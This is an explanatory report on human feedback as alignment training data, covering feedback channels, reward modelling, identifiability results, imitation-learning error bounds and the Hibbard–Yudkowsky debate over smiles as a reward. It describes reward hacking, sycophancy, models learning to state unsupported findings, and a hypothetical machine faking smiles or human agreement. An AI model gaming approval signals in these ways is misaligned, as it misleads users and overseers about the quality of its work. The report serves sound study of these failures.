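# Human feedback as alignment data: demonstrations, preferences and bodily approval signals, and how each fails

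## Types of human feedback and how they become training data

In machine learning, human feedback is information from people about how a system should behave, which developers use to train the system. It is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. People give feedback by writing example answers, choosing between two outputs, giving scores and correcting mistakes. Sometimes the feedback is only a facial expression, such as a frown, recorded by a camera. The best-known way of training on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI first used at production scale for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

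Developers need this data because they cannot write down what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to better behaviour. A programmer can write such a rule for chess, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, but nobody has a comparable rule for a tactful email. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in many real problems defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem, and that a true reward function may not exist where quality is a matter of taste. Developers therefore estimate the reward from what people do. Lambert's intuition for why this works as well as it does, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write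 a good one.

### The channels

A tenant asks an email-drafting assistant to "tell my landlord the heating has failed again", and the assistant writes a message. The tenant can then indicate what the message should have been like, and so can an annotator, a person who provides such information for training. Each route by which this information reaches the training process is a feedback channel.

Given an instruction to write an email, an annotator can write one from scratch. The developer stores the instruction with the email, and this pair is a demonstration, an example of the desired behaviour.

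Pairwise preferences are the most common type of human feedback for language models. The assistant produces two drafts and the annotator picks the better one. Many interfaces also ask how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that has no option for a tie. Anthropic's researchers still reduced each answer to A or B before training on it. The preferred draft may still be bad, since it only has to be better than the other one, and both may contain the same mistake.

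Evaluative feedback attaches a score to a single draft, such as four out of five or a thumbs-down. A correction changes the draft, as when the tenant deletes the second apology and sends the rest. A comment describes the draft in words, such as "too apologetic". *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, separates descriptive comments from edits and rewrites, which supply the new text directly. A description leaves more to interpretation. One simple way to train on a comment is to have a sentiment classifier label it as negative, neutral or positive and use the label as a score of −1, 0 or +1, but this discards the information that the draft was too apologetic.

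The last type of feedback comes from bodily signals. A webcam records the tenant grimacing at the opening line, though the tenant didn't intend the grimace as feedback. A model called a decoder then converts the recording into a numerical estimate of approval or perceived error. Researchers have also tried this with gaze and brain activity.

A single user action can provide several of these types of feedback. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants whose users edit a draft before using it, and describes three ways to learn from each edit. The developer can treat the final text as a demonstration, or as a preference, since the user evidently liked it more than the draft. The developer can also count the changes and train the assistant to reduce that number.

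The choice of reading matters because each relies on a different assumption about the user. Copying the final text makes sense if the user fixed everything that was wrong, while the preference reading only requires that the edit was an improvement. Misra and colleagues compared the two by measuring how much editing the drafts needed, as a fraction of their length. On email writing, this fell from 0.51 without training to 0.42 with copying and 0.34 with preference training. On a summarisation task copying did better, cutting the figure from 0.95 to 0.54, while preference training raised it to 1.08. But when the users in the training data fixed only some of the faults in each summary, copying barely helped (0.93). These users were simulated by a language model with a hidden list of style preferences, so the figures show how the two readings differ but are weak evidence of how real people edit.

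### What distinguishes one channel from another

Metz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted the feedback in them along nine dimensions. Four of these dimensions most affect what can go wrong.

Metz and colleagues classify feedback as explicit or implicit by how much processing the signal needs. A button press is explicit because the developer can use its value directly. A gesture or facial expression is implicit because a statistical model must first translate it, and the same is true of a comment in words. This translation adds a source of error that a button press doesn't have. For example, a webcam can miss a frown, and a decoder can mistake concentration for displeasure. From here on, this report uses "implicit feedback" more narrowly, to mean behaviour that the person did not intend as an evaluation.

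Feedback can be absolute, such as a rating of a single draft, or relative, such as a comparison of two drafts. Ratings carry more information in principle, since they show how good a draft is and not just which one is better. But they depend on how each person uses the scale. One annotator may give a 3 to a draft that another would give a 4, and an annotator who has just read five terrible drafts may be generous to the sixth. The usual argument for comparisons is that each draft serves as a reference point for the other.

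Developers can request feedback, or people can volunteer it. A developer who chooses which drafts annotators see knows how the sample was selected. With volunteered feedback, such as a thumbs-down, the sample depends on why users bother to respond. Metz and colleagues (2024) note that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to indicate a very good or very bad response. They also ask what silence means, since a user who presses nothing may be content or may have left.

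Finally, feedback can apply to a single step or a whole episode, which for the assistant means one phrase or the entire email. A thumbs-down on the email doesn't show which sentence caused it. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. A correction largely avoids it because the deletion shows where the problem was.

| Channel | Explicit or implicit | Absolute or relative | Requested or volunteered | Usual target |
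|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Explicit | Absolute | Either | Whole email |
| Pairwise preference | Explicit | Relative | Usually requested | Whole email |
| Rating | Explicit | Absolute | Either | Whole email |
| Correction | Explicit if meant to teach, implicit if the user only wants a usable email | Relative | Usually volunteered | Word or sentence |
| Comment in words | Explicit | Either | Either | Anything from a word to general habits |
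| Bodily reaction | Implicit | Absolute | Neither: a sensor records it | A moment of reading |

The channels also differ in how much effort they require from the person. A bodily reaction takes no conscious effort, a comparison takes a little, and a demonstration requires doing the task. A developer with a fixed budget therefore chooses between a few detailed examples and many that each contain less information.

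### From data to behaviour

Training changes the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions or producing answers. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to an instruction. Feedback can change the policy in two main ways.

The first is copying, in which the developer collects demonstrations and adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the replies that people wrote. This is supervised learning, and engineers call this stage supervised fine-tuning. It does not require a reward, but it also does not distinguish the features of a demonstration that matter from those that do not. If the annotators sign every email "Warm regards", the assistant will learn that as readily as it learns to state the problem in the first line.

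The second route goes through a reward model, a separate model that takes an instruction and a draft and returns a number, its prediction of how highly people would rate that draft. With ratings the fitting is straightforward. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions lie close to the scores that people gave. Comparisons contain no scores, so the developer needs an assumption that links choices to rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a statistics paper of 1952. It holds that the chance of a person preferring draft A to draft B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

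P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and the absolute level of the scores has no meaning.

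A more general version multiplies the difference in reward by a coefficient, often written β, that represents how reliably people choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the option with the higher reward. Developers rarely know the right value, and it may differ between annotators or kinds of question.

Other types of feedback can be used with the same formula. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback, using simulated robots and driving tasks. They treated a correction as a preference for the corrected behaviour over the original, and a demonstration as a preference for the demonstrated behaviour over random behaviour. Such conversions are based on a formal account in which all feedback is a choice from some set of options.

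The assistant writes a draft, the trained reward model scores it in place of a human annotator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring drafts more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, far more than any group of annotators could judge. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, so the assistant can already write passable emails when this stage begins.

The reward model is only reliable for drafts that resemble those it learned from, so developers add a penalty to keep the policy close to them. For each draft, training compares the probabilities that the new and starting policies give it, and lowers the score if the new policy is much more likely to write it. Averaged over drafts, this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from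 Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as keeping the model near the training distribution. With a heavy penalty, the assistant writes much as it did before, while a light one lets the policy pursue high scores even where the reward model is wrong. The penalty is one of the main controls on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a policy towards outputs with high reward. Collecting fresh comparisons on the current model's drafts also helps, and Lambert reports that developers consider such data the best kind, although there is little public documentation of this.

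Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred draft relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting policy. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it a standard alternative for open-weight models. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and errors in the comparisons still affect the policy.

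Some of the data in current systems comes from AI models that developers use to compare or criticise outputs. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

### Noise, bias and gaming

Noise is error in feedback that does not favour any particular kind of behaviour and shrinks when averaged. For example, a tired annotator comparing two nearly identical emails may pick one more or less at random. If annotators choose the better of two drafts 73% of the time, a single choice is wrong about one time in four, but the majority of 25 independent choices is wrong less than one time in a hundred. Reducing noise therefore costs money, because it takes more data. Metz and colleagues (2024) conjecture, from the structure of the task rather than from measurement, that comparisons will be the most consistent kind of feedback and demonstrations among the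 least, since a person who writes an email chooses from an enormous number of possible emails.

Bias is error that favours a particular kind of behaviour and does not average out. In medicine, for example, software drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 30,000 patient encounters and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no support in the material given to the software. The doctors were not necessarily wrong, because they had learned things by examining the patient or speaking to a colleague. But a model that learns to reproduce such notes learns to state findings for which it has no evidence. Collecting edits from more doctors would not remove this bias, because they would also know things that the software does not.

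Jeong and colleagues then tested the effect of training on edits. They could not release the real edits, so they used a language model to simulate edits on summaries of 5,821 hospital admissions from a public dataset. Training on the raw edits brought the output closer to what clinicians had written on several measures but also increased the amount of unsupported content. Removing the unsupported edits first, along with those that reflected personal style, kept much of the gain and largely avoided the increase in unsupported content. The email assistant could have the same problem. If the tenant adds "as we agreed on the phone on Tuesday", training on that edit rewards the assistant for inventing calls, because it had no access to the real one.

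Comparisons are also biased. According to Lambert, people tend to prefer long answers, give too much weight to the opening words, and favor answers that agree with them. This last bias contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes at the expense of accuracy.

A trained system or a person games an approval signal by raising it without improving the quality it is meant to measure. An approval signal is any measurement that someone treats as showing approval or disapproval, such as a click or a smile. Suppose the reward model has learned from its training data that courteous emails score well. Under enough optimisation pressure, the assistant may fill half of an email to a landlord with courtesies, which raises the score but makes the sentence about the heating harder to find. The assistant need not intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores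 well. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* lists this failure, under the names reward hacking and over-optimisation, among the documented problems of RLHF. People can also game a signal, as when an employee who knows that a camera is scoring her reaction to the company's new assistant smiles at every draft.

Bias and gaming are connected, but they need different tests. Bias is in the data before any policy trains on it, so researchers can look for it there. Gaming may appear only once a policy has been optimized against the signal, because optimization can find outputs that the signal scores too highly. A reward model can therefore agree well with annotators on ordinary drafts and still fail badly as a training target.

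### Why the kind of study matters

Researchers can detect noise fairly easily by asking the same person the same question twice. Detecting bias requires something to compare the feedback with, and feedback was collected because nobody could write down the right answer. Metz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that biases are hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward. Each kind of study works around this problem differently, and each workaround has a drawback.

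Mathematical work assumes a model of the person and proves what follows, for instance whether a type of feedback could identify the true reward even with unlimited data. Its conclusions hold only as far as the model resembles a real person. In simulations, the researcher chooses the true reward, generates feedback from it with a program, and can measure precisely how far the trained policy falls short. The simulated person makes only the errors that the programmer put in. Metz and colleagues (2025), for example, added random disturbances to a known reward. They warn that real feedback may contain various biases and call for studies with people to find suitable values for simulations.

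Studies of human feedback, first of demonstrations and corrections and then of comparisons and ratings, show the errors people really make, but they have been scarcer than the simulations that depend on them. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) complained that estimates of feedback quality often rested on simplified assumptions, and the two earlier human studies they described had 20 and 27 participants. Laboratory recordings of faces, voices, brain signals, gaze and mouse movement address the more basic question of whether the signal tracks approval at all, usually with better lighting and fewer distractions than in an office. Experiments on gaming the feedback add the optimisation pressure that studies of annotators alone leave out. Deployed systems have real users and real stakes, but the company running the system usually decides what outsiders can see, and several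 things tend to change at once, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to the feedback.

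## Mathematical results on what each type of feedback can reveal

To prove anything about feedback, a researcher has to assume how a person's choices depend on what the person wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed an assumption for robots, called reward-rational choice, that covers most types of feedback. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely to choose options with higher reward.

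### Feedback as a choice

The assumption has two parts. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function ψ translates each option into a behaviour of the system, because a reward applies to behaviour and not to, say, a press of a button. If r is the reward, the chance that the person picks option c is

P(c) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β is the reliability coefficient from the previous section. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

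| Feedback | Choice set | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour shown |
| Comparison | The two behaviours presented | The behaviour picked |
| Rating (up or down) | Up or down | Up: what the system did. Down: what the person had expected it to do |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | The original behaviour, adjusted to fit the change |

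The rating row follows what Jeon and colleagues call reward and punishment. They cite studies in which people rewarded a robot for how well it did relative to their expectations. A thumbs-up therefore means "better than I expected", and a user who expects little may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre email. Their example of a correction is a person pushing a robot arm at one moment of its movement. The grounding function spreads the push smoothly over the rest of the path, on the assumption that the person would not want the arm to jerk back a moment later.

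A developer can infer the reward from an observed choice with Bayes' rule, which weights each candidate reward by how well it predicted the choice. Suppose the tenant from the previous section could send one of three emails, and the developer considers two candidate rewards equally likely.

| Email | Reward if she wants brevity | Reward if she wants courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0 |
| Polite | 1 | 1 |
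| Effusive | 0 | 2 |

The tenant writes the plain email herself. With β = 1, someone who wants brevity would write it with probability e²/(e² + e + 1), about 67%, and someone who wants courtesy would write it with probability 1/(e² + e + 1), about 9%. The developer's belief that she wants brevity rises from 50% to 88%. If the assistant had shown her the plain and polite emails and she had picked the plain one, the probabilities of that choice would have been 73% and 27%, and the belief would have risen only to 73%.

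The demonstration moved the belief further than the comparison did because the tenant passed over the effusive email as well as the polite one. But demonstrations are not always more informative. Choosing the plain email over the effusive one in a comparison would also have taken the belief to 88%. If the tenant had instead written the polite email, which is equally likely under both rewards, the belief would have stayed at 50%. If she gives both the plain demonstration and the plain-over-polite comparison, the developer can multiply their likelihood ratios and reach 95%, as long as the two choices are independent given the reward.

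In simulations where a robot chose which type of feedback to request, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were the best choice later. Language models are usually trained in the same order.

### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

The example had only two candidate rewards. Without that restriction, many rewards fit the same data, even when the data are unlimited. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this ambiguity in 2000, in an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues extended the analysis to other types of feedback in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*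 (2022), and worked out which rewards each type leaves indistinguishable.

Two kinds of change to a reward recur in their results. The first is called potential shaping. For example, a household robot might receive 5 extra points whenever it enters the kitchen and lose 5 whenever it leaves. If its day starts and ends in the hall, these points cancel, so the best way to spend the day doesn't change. In general, shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the robot discounts later rewards.

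The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a chance event. Suppose a door leads to the study half the time and to the cellar half the time. The door has the same average value whether each room gives a reward of 1 or the study gives 2 and the cellar gives 0, so a person deciding whether to open it would behave the same way in both cases.

| Data, in unlimited quantity | What remains unknown about the reward |
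|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Anything that leaves the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs as the choice formula assumes | Shaping, the split between chance outcomes, and rewards for events that never arise |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with errors as the formula assumes | Shaping that treats all starting points alike, and rewards for events that never arise |
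| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with errors as the formula assumes | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Comparisons of fragments, without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which of them are zero |

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about the rewards than one who makes none. Under the choice formula, people confuse two options more often when their rewards are close, so one can estimate how far apart the rewards are from the error rate. Someone who always picks the better option reveals only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having enough data to measure the error rate for every pair. Real annotators may also err for other reasons, such as fatigue, and then the error rate no longer measures the difference in reward.

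How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. If the developer wants the best policy in the same environment, most of the ambiguity is harmless, because the same behaviour is best under all the remaining rewards. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance. For example, someone in the hall may know that the study is better than the hall and the hall better than the cellar, but that isn't enough to decide whether to open a door that could lead to either the study or the cellar.

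The ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes. In a new house where the door always leads to the cellar, one of the two rewards above gives the door a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, and no number of demonstrations in the old house could have distinguished them. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action has different consequences in two environments, a reward learned from demonstrations in the first can assign the action any value in the second. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. Combining types of feedback helps only if their ambiguities differ. Within one environment they mostly do not, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several.

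Language models that write a single reply are a simpler case. If annotators compare whole emails written for the same instruction, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, then enough comparisons determine the difference in reward between any two of those emails, and so which one is best. In practice, annotators' errors may not follow that model.

### Separating what people want from how they fail

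The results so far apply when the developer knows how the person turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the developer has to learn this too. They describe a person as a reward and a planner that converts the reward into behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness.

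Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. The tenant who writes to her landlord may want the heating repaired and be reasonably good at getting what she wants. Or she may want to stay cold and be so bad at pursuing her goals that she always does the opposite of what would achieve them. Or she may want nothing and write such emails regardless. All three explanations predict every email she will ever send. Observing her in more situations would help with some of the ambiguities above, but not with this one, because each explanation can be extended to cover the new situations.

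Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. A full account of the tenant's wants and failings is enough to compute her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into "she wants nothing and acts like this anyway", so this explanation is at most slightly longer than the true one. It also takes only a line or so to reverse the signs of both reward and planner, so that she wants the opposite and acts against that want. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the strength of each human bias.

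The main reply is that people infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice. They cite one method as a promising first attempt. It starts by treating the person as roughly rational, then adjusts its model of how the person chooses actions to fit systematic mistakes.

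Modest assumptions rule out the most absurd explanations. If people get what they want more often than they would by chance, then the tenant does not want to freeze. If she apologises twice in every email, it is harder to tell whether she values the apologies or makes them out of habit, because both are ordinary human traits. A developer can ask her, but then has to assume that her answer is more reliable than her emails.

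### When the model of the person is wrong

In practice, developers choose a model of the person and use it to fit the reward. Any part of that model can be wrong, and the resulting errors are systematic rather than random.

The developer may be wrong about the choice set. Suppose the tenant wrote the plain email because English is her second language and she didn't know the polite phrases. She could write only that email, so it is no evidence of her taste, and the developer's belief that she wants brevity should have stayed at 50%. Because the developer assumed she had three options, that belief rose to 88%, and a second plain email would raise it to 98%.

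Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because he notices only its flashy packaging. A robot programmed as if he had also considered the cheaper, larger bag would infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. They also simulated robots that learned from demonstrations on small grids containing lava. They gave these robots incorrect choice sets (the routes the demonstrator could have shown) and measured the loss by comparing each robot with one that had the correct choice set.

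The median loss was zero, because the error was often too small to change the robot's route. Large losses were concentrated in cases where the best route was unavailable to the demonstrator and each choice set contained routes missing from the other. The average loss in those cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the best route was also unavailable to the demonstrator but the robot's set included all of the demonstrator's options. In the worst case, the demonstrator picked the less bad of two terrible routes, which was the worst route in the set the robot assumed. The robot inferred that the demonstrator liked lava and long journeys, when the demonstrator wanted to avoid both. The choice sets were mostly random, so the figures show which kinds of error are dangerous but not how often people cause them.

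Freedman and colleagues also proved that some errors cancel on average. The expected loss is zero if the person would give the same feedback from either of two choice sets and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. Each harmful mistake is then offset by the reverse mistake, which helps by the same amount. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, since developers are more likely to forget a person's limitations than to invent them.

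Researchers may also be wrong about what people judge when they compare two clips of behaviour. Work in robotics usually assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher sum, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

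Their alternative is that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When outcomes involve no chance, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that an ideal policy would collect from that point on. Take a robot that loses 1 point per step and starts 5 steps from its goal, so V(start) = −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it 3 steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave it 7 steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have the same sum, −2, so the usual model treats them as equally good. Knox and colleagues (2022) also collected preferences from people in a grid-based task and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did.

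*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that if people do judge regret, existing methods learn the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. If the estimate is exact, using it as a reward is harmless. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so a policy that maximises the score behaves correctly. But estimates contain errors, and if these make the steps around a loop add up to slightly more than zero, going round the loop indefinitely can score higher than finishing the task.

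The distinction disappears when annotators compare complete replies to the same instruction, because both replies start from the same point and nothing follows them. It matters again in longer conversations, where an annotator may prefer a reply for what it makes possible later.

The last assumption is that all the comparisons come from one person, or from people who want the same thing. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when this assumption is false. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, with a value of −1, while it has a value of +10 for the other 20%. The average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so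 the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that omit the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Each vote counts the same however strong the preference behind it, so a large group with little at stake can outvote a small group that stands to gain or lose a great deal.

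The damage depends on how the differences between people are distributed. If they amount to random variation that is the same for every option, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value. Otherwise, no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ratings can recover it in principle, because a user can report a value such as +10, but only if everyone uses the scale in the same way, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. The average may also be the wrong target, since it gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. The Borda count also has a known problem in voting theory, which is that an annotator can sometimes help her favourite draft by falsely ranking its closest rival below drafts she likes less.

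Some of these disagreements can be detected in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of just one, and tested them on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of test cases built from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Scoring each reply by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises replies that annotators disagree about, cut this to 13% in the better of two versions, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

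### How copying errors accumulate

A developer can avoid these problems of inference by copying demonstrations directly, but one mistake can then lead to others, because each action affects the situations that follow. A language model writes an email roughly a word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it. If the assistant writes "as we agreed" where no annotator would have, it must continue an email unlike any in its training data and is more likely to go wrong again.

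Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average chance that the copy picks a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Until its first mistake, the copy is in exactly the situations that the expert would be in, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t, the error rate at that step. After the mistake there is no guarantee at all, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. This gives

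extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = T²ε

Some tasks do produce an extra cost that grows with the square of T, so no better general guarantee follows from ε alone.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The developer lets the copy act, asks the expert what the copy should have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data, trains again, and repeats. The data then include the situations that follow from the copy's own mistakes.

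We can bound the loss by supposing that the copy acts for some number of steps and the expert then takes over. Delaying the handover by one step adds loss only if the copy errs at that step. Let u be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. Each delay then adds at most u times the error rate at that step, and T delays add at most uTε. If the expert can recover from any mistake almost at once, u is about 1 and the bound is about Tε.

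For an email of 100 words and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1. Plain copying could therefore add the equivalent of 10 bad words per email on average, and DAgger one bad word in every ten emails. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum above lowers the worst case for plain copying to 5.05.

The hundredfold gap rests on assumptions that favour DAgger. If some mistakes are irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger's bound also measures ε in the copy's own situations, not the expert's. These are more varied and may be harder to learn, so the same model may have a higher error rate there. DAgger also requires an expert who is available throughout training and can say what to do in situations that a competent person would never have got into.

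More recent work has narrowed the gap by improving the guarantee for plain copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed how many demonstrations plain copying needs, instead of starting from a given ε. The copying they studied uses the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective for language models, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one model with the same parameters handles every step, then doubling the length of the task only doubles the number of demonstrations required, where the older analysis implied four times as many. They prove that under those conditions, asking the expert for advice during training cannot improve on plain copying in general, although it can with further assumptions about the policies.

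Human annotators don't satisfy the first condition, since the same person will word the same email differently on different days. For such experts, Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations must grow with the square of their length in the worst case, though a condition similar to easy recovery restores the slower growth. Their main results also assume that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly. This assumption fails whenever the expert knows something that isn't in the model's input, such as what the landlord promised on the phone.

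## Arguments and theorems about systems that optimise for approval

An error in a learned reward does little harm until a system uses that reward to choose its behaviour. People recognised this danger years before RLHF existed, when they argued over whether human smiles would be a safe reward for a very intelligent machine.

### Smiles as a reward

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, proposed controlling intelligent machines by giving them values. Bill Hibbard expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, and he doubted that rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could control them, because rules are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into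 more intelligent machines as a reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. Predictions of people's future happiness, health and wealth would also count. Hibbard warned against reducing all this to one number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a powerful machine would produce the pattern it had learned to recognise, whether or not anyone was happy. The mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an early version of the objection, in which either a euphoria drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a reward. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. In a 2006 draft book chapter,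 Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Hibbard answered in 2003 that only a very unintelligent machine would behave like this. An intelligent one, he argued, would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that happiness comes with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He gave the example that he values the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it would never occur to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

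Hibbard also defended the recogniser. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition more accurate than a person's. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. He had already revised the design in 2004 so that the machine keeps relearning who is human and who is happy, and people's agreement reinforces its judgments.

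Another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, suggested that the machine could switch on people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard replied that the reward should be long-term life satisfaction. He said most people would not see someone in that state as satisfied, and the machine would judge the same way because it would have learned from them to recognise satisfaction. Powell was not persuaded. He said he would not do this to people because he cares about what they say they want, whereas the machine would aim only to make them happy.

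Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* that the difficulty is deciding whether a new kind of object belongs with the smiles, not recognising images accurately. Telling a smiley face from a human face is trivial. Suppose the training data contain smiles, labelled positive, and frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. Two rules can fit these data perfectly, yet when the machine is later shown a molecular smiley face, one rule groups it with the smiles and the other with the cats.

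Labelled examples do not determine how to label the remaining cases. A grid of nine squares, each black or white, can show 512 different images. If someone labels 500 of them as smiles or not, there are still 2¹², or 4,096, ways to label the other twelve, and each of those twelve images is labelled a smile in half of them. The learning algorithm has to favour some of these labellings over others, and the data cannot show whether they match the person's judgement. In practice, algorithms often generalise sensibly to images like those in the training data. Yudkowsky worries about cases unlike any in the data, where people would decide by consulting their values, and perhaps by arguing, and so could not have labelled examples in advance.

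He added that a perfect recogniser would not be enough. A machine that classified every facial expression as Hibbard would could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The 2004 revision would make human agreement the goal, but a powerful machine could manufacture objects that resembled people agreeing.

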